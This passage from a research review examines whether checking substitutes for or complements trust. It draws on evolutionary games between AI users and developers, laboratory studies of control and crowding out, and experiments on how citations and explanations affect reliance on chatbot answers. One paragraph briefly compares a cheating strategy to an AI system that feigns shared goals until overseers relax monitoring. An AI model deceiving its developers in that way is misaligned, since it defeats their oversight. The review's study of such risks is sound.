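| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | 9 | −1.5 | 5 | −5.5 |
| Check, then trust | 9.765 | −1.5 | 8.825 | −5.5 |
| Check, then distrust | 9 | −0.735 | 5 | −1.675 |

When checking costs 1, a user who never checks earns 0.235 more from a safe developer than a user who checks and then trusts, but 8.5 less from an unsafe one. If a is the share of developers who are safe, never checking is better only when 0.235a > 8.5(1 − a), which requires more than about 97% of developers to be safe. When checking costs 5, the threshold falls to about 79%.

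Transparency that makes checking easier can therefore change what a sensible user does even if developers stay the same. Suppose 90% of developers are safe. If a check lowers the user's payoff by 5, adopting without ever checking earns 8 on average and checking then trusting earns about 7.4, so never checking is better. If a check lowers the payoff by only 1, checking then trusting earns about 8.6 and is better.

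A lower cost of checking also helps cautious people start using a system. When a check costs 1, checking and then trusting is better than staying away once about 13% of developers are safe. When a check costs 5, that threshold is about 38%, and for someone who never checks it is 50%.

Cost here means everything a check requires of the user, including time and expertise, so publishing a system's code does not make checking easy for most people.

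### Three long-run outcomes

Developers in the game earn money whenever a user adopts their system. Building a safe system costs them extra, and an unsafe one exposes them to a fine. If users never check, safety pays only if the fine is larger than the extra cost. If users check, an unsafe developer makes only one sale before the users leave.

In one set of simulations, Bashir and colleagues used ten rounds, an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 0.5 and a fine of 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of 0.39 from one who does. Developers therefore earn more by being safe if at least about 11% of users check and the rest adopt without checking.

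A few vigilant users can therefore protect everyone. But each of them would save money by leaving the checking to others, and if too many do, unsafe systems become profitable again.

Bashir and colleagues prove that three simple outcomes can be stable, meaning that if a few people try another strategy, they do worse and the population returns to where it was.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
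|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and developers build unsafe systems | Unsafe systems do users net harm |
| Everybody adopts, and developers build unsafe systems | Unsafe systems still give users some net benefit, and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Everybody adopts, and developers build safe systems | The fine is larger than the cost of safety |

The second outcome might describe a chatbot that leaks personal data but is so useful that people keep using it. Only the third outcome is desirable. Its condition does not include the cost of checking, and once it is established nobody checks, because the fine is enough to keep developers acting safely. Users no longer need to watch developers, but they depend completely on whoever imposes the fine.

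A large fine does not guarantee the good outcome. If unsafe systems are harmful, the first outcome is also stable, since a developer without customers pays no fine and saves the cost of safety. The outcome a population reaches depends on where it starts, and the cost of checking can affect how it gets there.

Checking can also make up for a low fine, at least for a time. In the simulations with a fine of 0.1, the good outcome was not stable, but at the lowest checking cost developers still moved to building only safe systems. At a checking cost of 0.5, an eighth of the user's benefit from a safe system, the population went through cycles in which users checked less, developers built unsafe systems, and users started checking more again. At a cost of 1, users stopped using the technology and developers stopped building safe systems.

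Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Safe development now survived a checking cost of 1, because some users continued to check and then trust. At a cost of 2, those users disappeared and developers turned to unsafe systems. But when users and developers experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. The highest checking cost at which safe development survives therefore depends heavily on how users and developers learn, and we should not apply these figures to a real market.

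Bashir and colleagues conclude that good outcomes need both cheap checking and meaningful penalties. This is reasonable policy advice, but their stability result is narrower. A large enough fine can maintain the good outcome without any checking. Cheap checking helps a population reach that outcome and offers some protection when fines are too low.

### How far the definition and assumptions drive the results

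If trust means checking less, its benefit is the cost of the checks it avoids. In the worked example, when a check costs 1, a user who checks and then trusts a safe developer earns 0.765 more than one who always checks. The difference rises to 3.825 when a check costs 5 and disappears when it costs nothing. Trust therefore matters less as the cost of checking falls, which makes checking a substitute for trust in the sense defined earlier. But this follows from defining trust as checking less, and it does not show whether a person's willingness to depend on a system matters less when checking is easy.

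The calculation of when checking is worthwhile depends on some questionable assumptions, though not on what we call trust. In the payoff table, users who have abandoned an unsafe system keep checking it every round. If they stopped after the first check, the thresholds in the worked example would be about 98% and 89% instead of 97% and 79%. Easier checking would still favour vigilance, but the effect would be about half as large.

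A developer who never changes is also unusually easy to catch, because one check reveals everything and later checks are wasted effort. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies a harder case, in which some players behave well until the other player trusts them and then start to cheat. In a 50-round game with three initial checks, the paper's formula implies that a player who later checks 25% of the time will be cheated for about 4 rounds before noticing, while one who checks 4% of the time will be cheated for about 21.

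Han and colleagues found that a moderate rate of checking was usually best, because frequent checks use up resources and rare ones leave cheats undetected. When checking took few resources but trusting players rarely did it, adding these players to the population reduced cooperation because cheats could exploit them. So a transparency tool that takes few resources to use gives little protection if people stop using it once they feel satisfied.

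The same danger could arise with an AI system. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the cheating strategy to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals until they relax their oversight. In the paper's model, checking rates are fixed, and players who lose trust never regain it.

Perret and colleagues also find a benefit of checking less. When players sometimes make mistakes, two players who always check can fall into a cycle of retaliation after a single mistake. A trusting player often misses the mistake, and cooperation continues. Trusting strategies still increased cooperation when players made mistakes in up to 10% of their moves. This may be relevant to a company's relationship with a supplier, but it is a poor argument for checking a chatbot less, because missing a chatbot's mistake avoids no retaliation and leaves the user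 with a wrong answer.

Every check in the game is also accurate. A tool that missed half of all problems would let an unsafe system pass three independent checks one time in eight. But Bashir and colleagues may understate the value of checking, because the fine does not depend on what users find. If regulators learn about unsafe systems from users' complaints, easier checking would also make fines more likely.

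Some evidence suggests that people check roughly as these models predict. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked less when checking cost money, and less in later rounds. This supports the models' predictions about the person checking, but not about the person being checked.

The game of users and developers cannot produce crowding out, in which checking weakens people's sense of duty or pride in their work, because its developers respond only to income, safety costs and fines. Loi and colleagues also exclude it. They mention workers who resent supervision and try to undermine it, but in their formula, confidence must rise with monitoring.

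A modeller could add developers' resentment to the game as an extra cost of building safe systems for users who check. In the simulations with a fine of 0.1, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from such users and an unsafe one earns 0.39, so the extra cost would have to exceed 3.11 to make unsafe systems more profitable. Few companies would give up that much income out of resentment, but an engineer who can skip a tedious safety test without anyone noticing has much less to lose.

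## Experiments between people: when checking weakens trust and when it helps

Unlike the developers in the evolutionary game, real people can resent being checked. To study how they react, economists have paid volunteers to play simpler games in a laboratory. One player usually acts as an employer and the other as a worker, although most participants are students and the instructions often use neutral words such as "buyer" and "seller".

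Laboratory games avoid a problem with evidence from real companies. Managers there may watch the people they already distrust, so poor work among closely watched staff would be weak evidence that the watching caused it.

In these games, "checking" can mean that an employer looks at what a worker did, limits what the worker may do, or attaches a fine or bonus to the result. Most transparency tools only let people look. Most of the evidence for crowding out comes from limits and fines, so it does not apply directly to a cited source or an audit trail.

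### Limits on what people may do

The best-known experiment is Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Each worker started with 120 points and decided how many to give to an employer, who received two points for every point given. The employer could first require a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group, or leave the choice free. Workers stated what they would give in either case. The players were anonymous and interacted only once.

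When the minimum was 5 or 10 points, most workers gave less if the employer imposed it than if they were free to choose, and employers who imposed it earned less on average. If workers were selfish, a minimum would only help the employer, because they would give nothing when free to choose and the minimum otherwise. Most employers in these two groups seem to have expected the loss, because they left workers free to choose. When the minimum was 20 points, the gains and losses from imposing it roughly cancelled out.

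Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, split the result into two parts. Suppose the minimum is m, and a worker would give f points if free and c points if controlled. The minimum then changes the employer's income by:

2(c − f) = 2 × max(m − f, 0) + 2 × (c − max(m, f))

The first term is the direct effect of forcing low givers up to the minimum. The second is the worker's reaction, and when it is negative, control has hidden costs. Suppose the minimum is 10. A worker who would have given nothing now gives 10, and the employer gains 20. A more generous worker who would have given 30 takes offence and gives 15, and the employer loses 30. If there are equal numbers of each kind, the employer loses an average of 5 points per worker by setting the minimum.

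Whether control helps therefore depends on how many generous workers there are and how strongly they react. Other researchers found weaker reactions than Falk and Kosfeld did. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points three times, with 364 students in Germany and Italy. The hidden costs were mostly small and rarely outweighed the direct benefit of control. The same researchers also found mostly small effects in a later article with 476 participants.

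But when a questionnaire asked the students to imagine various workplaces, they said that control would make them less motivated, much as Falk and Kosfeld's participants had. Ploner and colleagues then ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and this time the hidden costs of control outweighed the benefits. This may be because people are more generous when generosity costs them nothing, so they can cut back more when someone offends them. Surveys that ask employees how they would react to monitoring may exaggerate the reaction for the same reason.

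Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters imposed the minimum instead of the employer, and the negative reaction disappeared. Workers apparently objected more to the employer's decision to control them than to the limit itself.

Schnedler and Vadovic explain this with a model of guilt. Their worker feels guilty about giving less than the employer expects, and the worker's satisfaction is:

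120 − x − θ × max(0, 2(μ − x))

Here x is the gift, μ is what the worker thinks the employer expects, and θ is the strength of the guilt. Up to μ, each extra point costs the worker 1 and removes 2θ of guilt, so a worker whose θ is above one half gives exactly μ. A minimum of 10 lowers this worker's gift only if it makes the worker think the employer expects less. Schnedler and Vadovic call control legitimate when it does not have this effect. They predicted that workers would be more likely to see control as legitimate if it was not aimed at one person, or if it protected the employer's property.

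They tested this with three versions of the game, all with the same minimum. In the second version, a computer program that always gave as little as possible took the worker's place half the time, and the employer had to decide on the minimum without knowing whether it would apply to the worker or the program. In the third version, the payoffs were the same as in the first, but the employer started with 20 points, and a worker who was not controlled could take them.

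| Version | Workers who gave less when controlled | Average effect of workers' reactions on the employer | Employers who imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one worker | 37% | −6.88 points | 23 of 33 |
| Also applied to a selfish program | 9% | −2.06 points | 32 of 33 |
| Protected the employer's points | 11% | +6.11 points | 32 of 36 |

The positive figure in the last row comes from a single worker who gave the maximum when controlled and nothing otherwise. Without that worker, the figure is negative, but the hidden costs are still significantly lower than in the first version. Even in the first version, the direct effect of control gained employers 8.31 points, so control did them no significant harm overall.

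These percentages are rough because each version had only about 33 pairs, but the pattern fits the idea that people resent control when they take it as a judgement of themselves. A rule that applies to everyone implies less about any one person, and a worker who already expects the rule learns little from it. In the version with the computer program, all 33 workers expected the employer to impose the minimum, compared with 28 of 32 in the first version.

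### Fines and bonuses that outlast their use

Penalties leave people free to choose but make some choices more expensive. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight related experiments on penalties with 500 students in Switzerland. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 20. A worker who accepted could then choose any level. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35 points, and each unit after the first cost the worker 7 points.

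In some rounds the employer could also announce a fine for missing the target or a bonus for reaching it, either one up to 80 points. A worker gains by meeting a target of e only if the fine or bonus is at least 7e − 7, so incentives alone could secure an effort of at most 12, and any higher effort required goodwill.

When the incentives were strong enough to make the target worth meeting, about three-quarters of workers did exactly what paid them best, and hardly anyone did more. Most of the rest gave the minimum effort of 1. Among players who met a new partner each round, incentives raised average effort from about 4.5 to 6.3. After ten rounds, Gächter and colleagues removed the incentives, and average effort fell to 1.8. In the same rounds, workers who had never faced a fine or bonus averaged 4.2.

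How incentives affected effort after they ended depended on the participants' history. Among strangers who first had ten rounds without incentives, later effort was 3.0, compared with 4.2 in the group that never had incentives, and the difference was not statistically significant. In pairs that stayed together throughout, effort was 12.6 after incentives ended and 16.9 in the group that never had them, a large and statistically significant difference. Fines and bonuses did not significantly raise effort in these pairs even while they applied, because the prospect of working together again already motivated the workers.

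Most of the loss came from employers, who offered lower wages after the incentives ended. Resentful workers explain only part of it. Workers who gave more than the minimum effort responded to a given wage much as before, although in one comparison more workers dropped to the minimum. Among strangers who began with incentives, employers became less generous even though they had seen more effort than employers in the comparison group. They may have attributed that effort to the incentives, as Mayer and colleagues' warning about strong control systems suggests.

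Partners in these experiments could see each other's choices whether or not there was a fine, so the loss of goodwill cannot have come from observation. An audit trail resembles the rounds without a fine if it only records what happened, and the rounds with a fine if it automatically triggers a penalty.

### Looking at what people did

There is less evidence that observation alone causes resentment. *Crowding Out Trust* (Guerra, 2002) tested how verification affects honest traders. Trustworthy participants were willing to punish people who used verification, or to seek compensation from them, because verification deprived participants of a chance to show that they deserved trust. An honest developer facing a suspicious auditor is in a similar position, so we cannot treat observation as harmless.

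Other studies find that monitoring both disciplines and discourages people. Goeschl and Jarke's *Trust, but verify?* describes an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval (2008) in which employers chose how intensively to monitor workers, at a cost to themselves. Workers made more effort when they were monitored more, but when the same employer and worker stayed paired, monitoring also weakened the worker's own motivation, which offset some of the gain. The same review describes a field experiment in which Nagin and colleagues varied how often a company audited the sales figures of its call-centre staff. Many employees cheated when audits became less likely, but a significant share did not.

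The call-centre result matters for the choice between trust and checking because audits correct little among people who would behave well anyway. But if managers can't tell those people from the ones who would misbehave, they have to audit everyone, and they may offend the honest employees while deterring the others.

Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, also ran their own experiment on the person doing the checking. They put 152 students into pairs for twelve rounds. In each round, the first player chose whether to invest. If the first player stayed out, both players received 15 tokens. If the first player invested, the second player could share the proceeds, which gave the first player 30 tokens and the second 25, or keep them, which gave the first player 5 and the second 50.

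In some pairs, the first player saw the outcome automatically. In others, the first player could ask to see it for free, and in the rest, they had to pay 5 tokens to see it. A first player who did not check learned nothing about that round until the game was over. The second player knew that the first player could check but never found out whether they had.

| How the first player saw the outcome | Rounds with an investment | Investments checked | Average joint earnings per round |
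|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 63.9% | All | 46.0 tokens |
| By asking, free of charge | 69.4% | 233 of 233 | 47.3 tokens |
| By paying 5 tokens | 70.6% | 119 of 254 | 46.0 tokens |

Goeschl and Jarke had expected the fee to reduce trust, but the differences in investment and earnings were not statistically significant. First players who had to pay checked mostly in the early rounds. After round five, investing without checking became the most common choice. This resembles the evolutionary model's strategy of checking and then trusting, and the students arrived at it without being told to.

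The payoffs help explain why the fee did not deter them. If p is the chance that the second player shares, investing without a check returns 5 + 25p tokens on average, which beats staying out when p is above 40%. For someone who pays to check every round, p has to be above 60%. In the group with automatic information, second players shared 82.6% of the time, so investing would have been worthwhile even with a paid check every round. A fee that was larger relative to the gain, or less honest partners, might have produced a different result.

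"Trust" here means choosing to invest, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude. Jon Elster's stricter definition rules out monitoring. By that definition, nobody trusted when checking was free, while first players trusted in 37.5% of rounds when checking cost 5 tokens. The higher price would then seem to have created trust, even though people invested about as often as before.

Goeschl and Jarke kept the checks secret so that resentment at being checked could not affect the results. The experiment shows that having to decide whether to check does not necessarily make people less willing to rely on someone, but it cannot show how the other person would have reacted to a visible check. It also had no group in which checking was impossible, so it did not measure the value of being able to check at all. With 18 to 30 pairs in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

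### When a track record makes trust more useful

*The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) varied trust and checking separately in an experiment with 629 participants. This is necessary to find out whether the two are substitutes or complements, and none of the experiments described so far did it. The paper defines trust as a belief that other people are trustworthy, which is narrower than a willingness to depend on them.

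Each market had seven employers and ten workers, who traded for 15 periods. An employer offered a wage, and a worker who accepted it chose an effort from 1 to 9. The employer never saw the effort, only whether the trade produced 100 points or 10. Each level of effort added 10 percentage points to the chance of producing 100, so an employer could judge effort more reliably from a series of results than from a single one, which could mislead. A worker at level 8 would produce 100 points three times in a row about half the time, while a worker at level 2 would do so less than 1% of the time.

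Bartling and colleagues varied trust by showing employers a real example from an earlier experiment. Some saw a market in which workers had repaid high wages with high effort, and others saw one in which effort had stayed low whatever the wage. The examples shifted employers' expectations by similar amounts in every environment. Workers saw no example and did not know that employers had seen one.

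The main part of the experiment compared three environments:

- **Weak enforcement:** employers could promise one wage and pay another, and identity numbers changed every period, so nobody could build up a record.
- **Medium enforcement:** employers had to pay the wage they promised, but identity numbers still changed.
- **Strong enforcement:** wages were binding and identity numbers stayed the same, so employers could remember how their own workers had performed and make offers to them by number.

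Workers could choose any effort in all three. The table gives averages over all periods, and those for strong enforcement are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Enforcement | Wage paid, low-trust employers | Wage paid, high-trust employers | Effort, low-trust markets | Effort, high-trust markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8.5 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 16.5 | 33.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
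| Strong | 17.6 | 43.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

High trust raised effort by 0.1 units under weak enforcement, 1.4 under medium enforcement and about 2.2 under strong enforcement. Each unit of effort added 9 points to the expected value of a trade and cost the worker at most 3, so the increase under strong enforcement was worth about 19 points per trade before the worker's extra costs. Trust raised effort more when enforcement was stronger, so the two are complements in the sense defined at the start. The growth in trust's effect from medium to strong enforcement was statistically clear only when Bartling and colleagues left out the last five periods of the strong environment, in which effort fell because workers had little future business to protect.

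When enforcement was weak, employers promised high wages but kept their promises in only about one trade in eight. Workers soon stopped responding to the promises, so employers who trusted their workers achieved nothing by it.

Binding wages solved that problem, and workers who liked to return a favour now did so. But others took the high wage and made little effort, and employers could not tell in advance which kind of worker they were hiring. On average, the high wages were not profitable. Trusting employers gradually discovered this and lowered their offers, and the benefit of trust faded.

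Stable identities made the benefit last. A trusting employer offered high wages, learned which workers repaid them with effort, and kept hiring those workers. A distrustful employer offered low wages from the start, received little effort, and so never had reason to change. Each employer's offers produced evidence that seemed to confirm the belief behind them. Both employers had the same enforcement tools, but only the trusting one took the initial risk that made the tools useful.

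The experiment's fourth environment, called "transparency", was the same as strong enforcement, except that employers could see the results of every worker in the market, up to seven per period, instead of only their own worker's result. Bartling and colleagues ran it only with employers who had seen the discouraging example, and concluded that enforcement this strong can substitute for trust.

A plausible reason is that employers could learn who was reliable from risks others had taken, without taking one themselves. Workers also had more to gain from good work, since every possible employer would see the result. But there was no high-trust version of this environment, so we can't measure how much difference trust still made.

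Trust can thus matter more when track records are private and less when they are shared. The same could be true of transparency tools. If each hospital learns about a diagnostic program only by using it, hospitals willing to try the program gain information that wary ones never get. If all the hospitals that use it publish the error rates they find, a wary hospital can learn just as much, and its initial attitude matters less.

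Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested a different kind of visibility in a 936-person experiment on markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, such as car repair. Some buyers had verifiability, so they could see which service the seller had provided and could not be charged for another. Some buyers had liability, so the seller had to provide a service good enough to solve the problem. Theory predicts that either should make the market efficient, but in the experiment liability was crucial and verifiability made little difference at best.

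An itemised garage bill may prove that a car's gearbox was replaced, but not that it needed replacing. A record that an AI system consulted ten medical articles before recommending a drug has the same weakness, unless someone who understands the articles examines the recommendation or someone is liable if it is wrong.

### Users, models and developers

These results apply to AI only where the people or systems involved resemble the players in relevant ways. Users most closely resemble Goeschl and Jarke's first player. Every first player who could check for free did so, although some writers have suggested that checking feels uncomfortable because it admits distrust. Users should have even less reason to feel awkward about checking a chatbot. In *Social preferences toward humans and machines*, an online experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated substantially more towards a machine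 when they knew a person would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would.

The paid check is the more realistic comparison, since following a citation takes time. Students who had to pay checked less than half their investments and relied increasingly on what they had learned in the early rounds. That is sensible when the partner and task stay the same, but riskier with a chatbot. The students' checks were also always accurate and easy to interpret, unlike checking a claim against a technical source that only partly supports it.

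We have no reason to expect the model itself to show the crowding out seen in people. Schnedler and Vadovic's workers reduced their gifts because they inferred what another person expected of them, while the selfish program in the same experiment gave the minimum regardless. Whether a model behaves differently when its input reveals monitoring is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by testing models.

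Limits on a model can have other drawbacks. If a hospital prevents its software from recommending certain treatments, it loses the benefit of those recommendations in cases where they would have been right. The hospital can estimate this direct loss from past cases without having to account for resentment.

Developers are people, so they may resent being checked, but the evidence on legitimate control suggests that the form of the check matters. A law that requires every developer to accept an audit resembles the minimum that Falk and Kosfeld's experimenters imposed, which had no negative effect. A customer who singles out one supplier for extra scrutiny is more like the employer who chose to control one worker. Checks that visibly protect something, such as patients' records, should also cause less offence than checks with no stated purpose.

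In Gächter and colleagues' experiments, workers usually met an enforceable target exactly and did no more. A developer who faces a fine for failing a specific safety test may likewise pass that test and stop looking for other flaws. This danger is greatest where the test covers only part of what matters, which is also where Nguyen's argument about public measures applies. Regulators can reduce it by testing more widely, but finding unknown flaws will always depend partly on engineers doing more than the rules require.

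None of these experiments involved AI companies, so the results are a better guide to how individual engineers and testers might react than to how a whole company would.

### Employees whose work AI evaluates

Employees are most likely to resent checks that involve AI, and there is direct evidence about them. In July 2025 the economist Martin Abel registered a trial called *The Effect of AI vs Human Monitoring on Intrinsic Motivation*. *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following May. The participants were 1,491 Americans who had volunteered to write fundraising messages for a charity that addresses food shortages.

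The volunteers learned either that a group of people would evaluate their message or that an AI algorithm would. Some were also paid based on the evaluation. To measure effort, Abel and colleagues secretly timed how long each volunteer spent writing.

Among volunteers who received performance pay, those who expected an AI evaluation wrote for 23 seconds less, out of roughly five minutes, than those who expected a human one. Without pay, the difference was 7 seconds and not statistically significant. The effect was larger among the less committed volunteers, whose support for tackling food shortages was below the median. Expecting an AI evaluation reduced their writing time by 36 to 40 seconds, or 12–14%, with or without pay. It made no detectable difference to the more committed half. Abel and colleagues planned the comparison by commitment before they analysed the data, which makes a chance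 finding less likely.

The effect on message quality was small. Spending an extra 162 seconds writing was associated with a rise in quality of only 0.08 standard deviations, so spending 40 seconds less would correspond to a drop of about 0.02. When other people rated the messages, AI evaluation lowered quality only in the unpaid group, by about 2 points out of 100, and the evidence for this was weak.

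Volunteers rated the AI as less fair, less transparent and less able to recognise an effective message. Their doubts about its ability explained much more of the lost effort than their views on fairness or transparency. These doubts differ from the wounded pride in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. Someone who feels no resentment might still reasonably stop sooner, because there is less point in polishing a message if the evaluator can't tell a good one from a mediocre one.

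As the *Pre-analysis Plan* set out, the trial also tested whether telling people about an AI's human-like criteria would reduce their bias against it. One group of unpaid volunteers learned that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable their message was. They believed this, but they did not think better of the evaluation or put in more effort. Knowing an evaluator's criteria does little to reassure someone who doubts that the evaluator can apply them. Showing people that the AI's ratings agreed with those of human readers would address that doubt more directly, but the trial did not test this.

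A week later, volunteers found out whether their message had scored above or below the median, and Abel and colleagues invited them to write a campaign slogan for no extra money. Volunteers who got bad news from the AI made less effort than those who got it from people, although the difference was statistically significant only among those who had not received performance pay. After good news, effort did not differ significantly, but volunteers still considered the AI less fair and less effective.

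Every volunteer in the trial expected some evaluation, so the trial compares two kinds of checker and doesn't show whether checking itself reduces effort. The volunteers also chose to take part, and did a single task that took a few minutes. An employee whose every phone call is scored by software for years has more reason to resent the checking, but also more opportunity to find out whether the scores are accurate.

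## Experiments with AI answers: sources, explanations and visible steps

The charity volunteers had to decide how hard to work for an AI evaluator. Chatbot users instead have to decide whether to believe an answer. To help them, developers offer links to sources, written explanations and views of the system's intermediate steps.

People can use these tools to check an answer, for example by opening a link and comparing the page with the claim, which can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They can also take a tool's presence as a sign of quality, much as a reader may think a book scholarly because it has footnotes, without reading any of them. If that sign comes with every answer, it makes right and wrong answers alike look better, so it can't help people tell them apart.

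In 2021, before chatbots became popular, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues showed the same year that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

### Citations that few people check

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how citations affect trust. The 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own in March 2024. They saw answers with no citations, one citation or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some of those who saw citations got links to relevant web pages, while the others got unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions.

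The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase was statistically significant but less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and five citations did no better than one.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures only weakly support this. After adjustment for age, education and similar characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones and only 0.13 points higher than no citations, and the second difference could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. A large randomised study of AI search, also from 2025, supports the claim by finding that even wrong links raised people's trust.

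Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, by holding the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address. Relevant and random citations looked the same until checked, and there were too few checks to explain why answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower on average. To produce that gap, the checked answers would have had to score nearly 3 points lower, but those with random citations still averaged 7.55. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to chance differences between the groups.

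Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or doubt may have led them to check, since participants chose when to check and someone who already finds an answer odd has more reason to look at its source. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to decide at random which answers people check.

After people looked at a random citation, their trust in the next few answers did not fall significantly. This eases the concern that checking sources crowds out trust, but it also suggests that people's trust may be poorly calibrated, since an irrelevant link is a good reason to be warier.

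The experiment measured only trust. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the extra trust may have been justified. Participants also never had to act on that trust.

### Sources that can contradict a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result from an experiment on reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a prepared reply from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

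| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The last column shows whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The first row is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Participants accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources.

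When the AI gave no explanation, adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points. Acceptance of right answers rose by 6 points, but that increase was not statistically significant on its own.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants opened one for only 26% of the answers that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. As in the experiment on trust, people chose whether to check, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between those who checked and those who didn't. The main result avoids that problem because the researchers decided which answers came with sources.

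Participants who opened a link still went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but they did not always make the error obvious. These participants also spent only about two minutes on the whole question.

People also treated the links as a sign of quality. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. In a questionnaire, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta when an answer had no sources. These habits would do more harm if the links were bad, because users who never opened them would be reassured by sources that didn't support the answer. Kim and colleagues mention an evaluation of AI search engines which found that the links often didn't support the engines' answers.

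Theta was also far less accurate than current systems, which affects how the tools compare. Theta was right half the time, and participants gave the correct answer 53% of the time with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from the system in the earlier example, which gets 80 answers in 100 right, they would score 65% with sources, 66% with explanations and 69% with both, all below the 80% they would get by accepting everything. People would probably accept more answers from a system they knew was this accurate, but a tool that encourages doubt is still less useful when errors are rare.

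### Explanations compared with the original documents

Explanations made Theta's answers more persuasive, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants rated how well each reply justified its answer, and replies with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one.

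Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The reply about South America said that more than two-thirds of its people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still accepted 70% of these self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

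Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with the documents they describe. They gave 162 people a table of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. The facts included the place of each study, the technology the researchers used and their main finding. About 30% were wrong because the experimenters had replaced correct answers with plausible false ones. Participants marked each fact as correct or incorrect. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's keywords, and the third saw an explanation by a second AI.

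| Measure | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The estimates in the fourth row follow from the two rows above it. If a is the share of right answers that people accept and c is the share of wrong answers they catch, then:

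- accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3c
- acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)
- so c = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people made very different kinds of mistakes depending on what they were shown. People with explanations accepted almost every right answer but missed most of the wrong ones. If a medical researcher checked a dataset of 100 facts, 30 of them wrong, about 18 errors would remain with explanations, compared with about 8 with the whole article and 6 with the three paragraphs.

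The explanations did badly partly because of how Irons and colleagues produced them. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a false answer anyway. Participants who relied on it were trusting what looked like an independent checker but usually defended the answer. The result is therefore a warning about that arrangement more than about AI explanations in general. Irons and colleagues mention early evidence that explanations giving the case for and against a claim reduce over-reliance, though they don't eliminate it.

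The group with explanations also rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the facts more than a point higher, out of 7, than the other groups did. Yet they trusted the explanations no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs. People who reported more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts also accepted more of its answers. However, they answered the trust questions at the end, so some may have trusted it because they had found so little wrong with its work.

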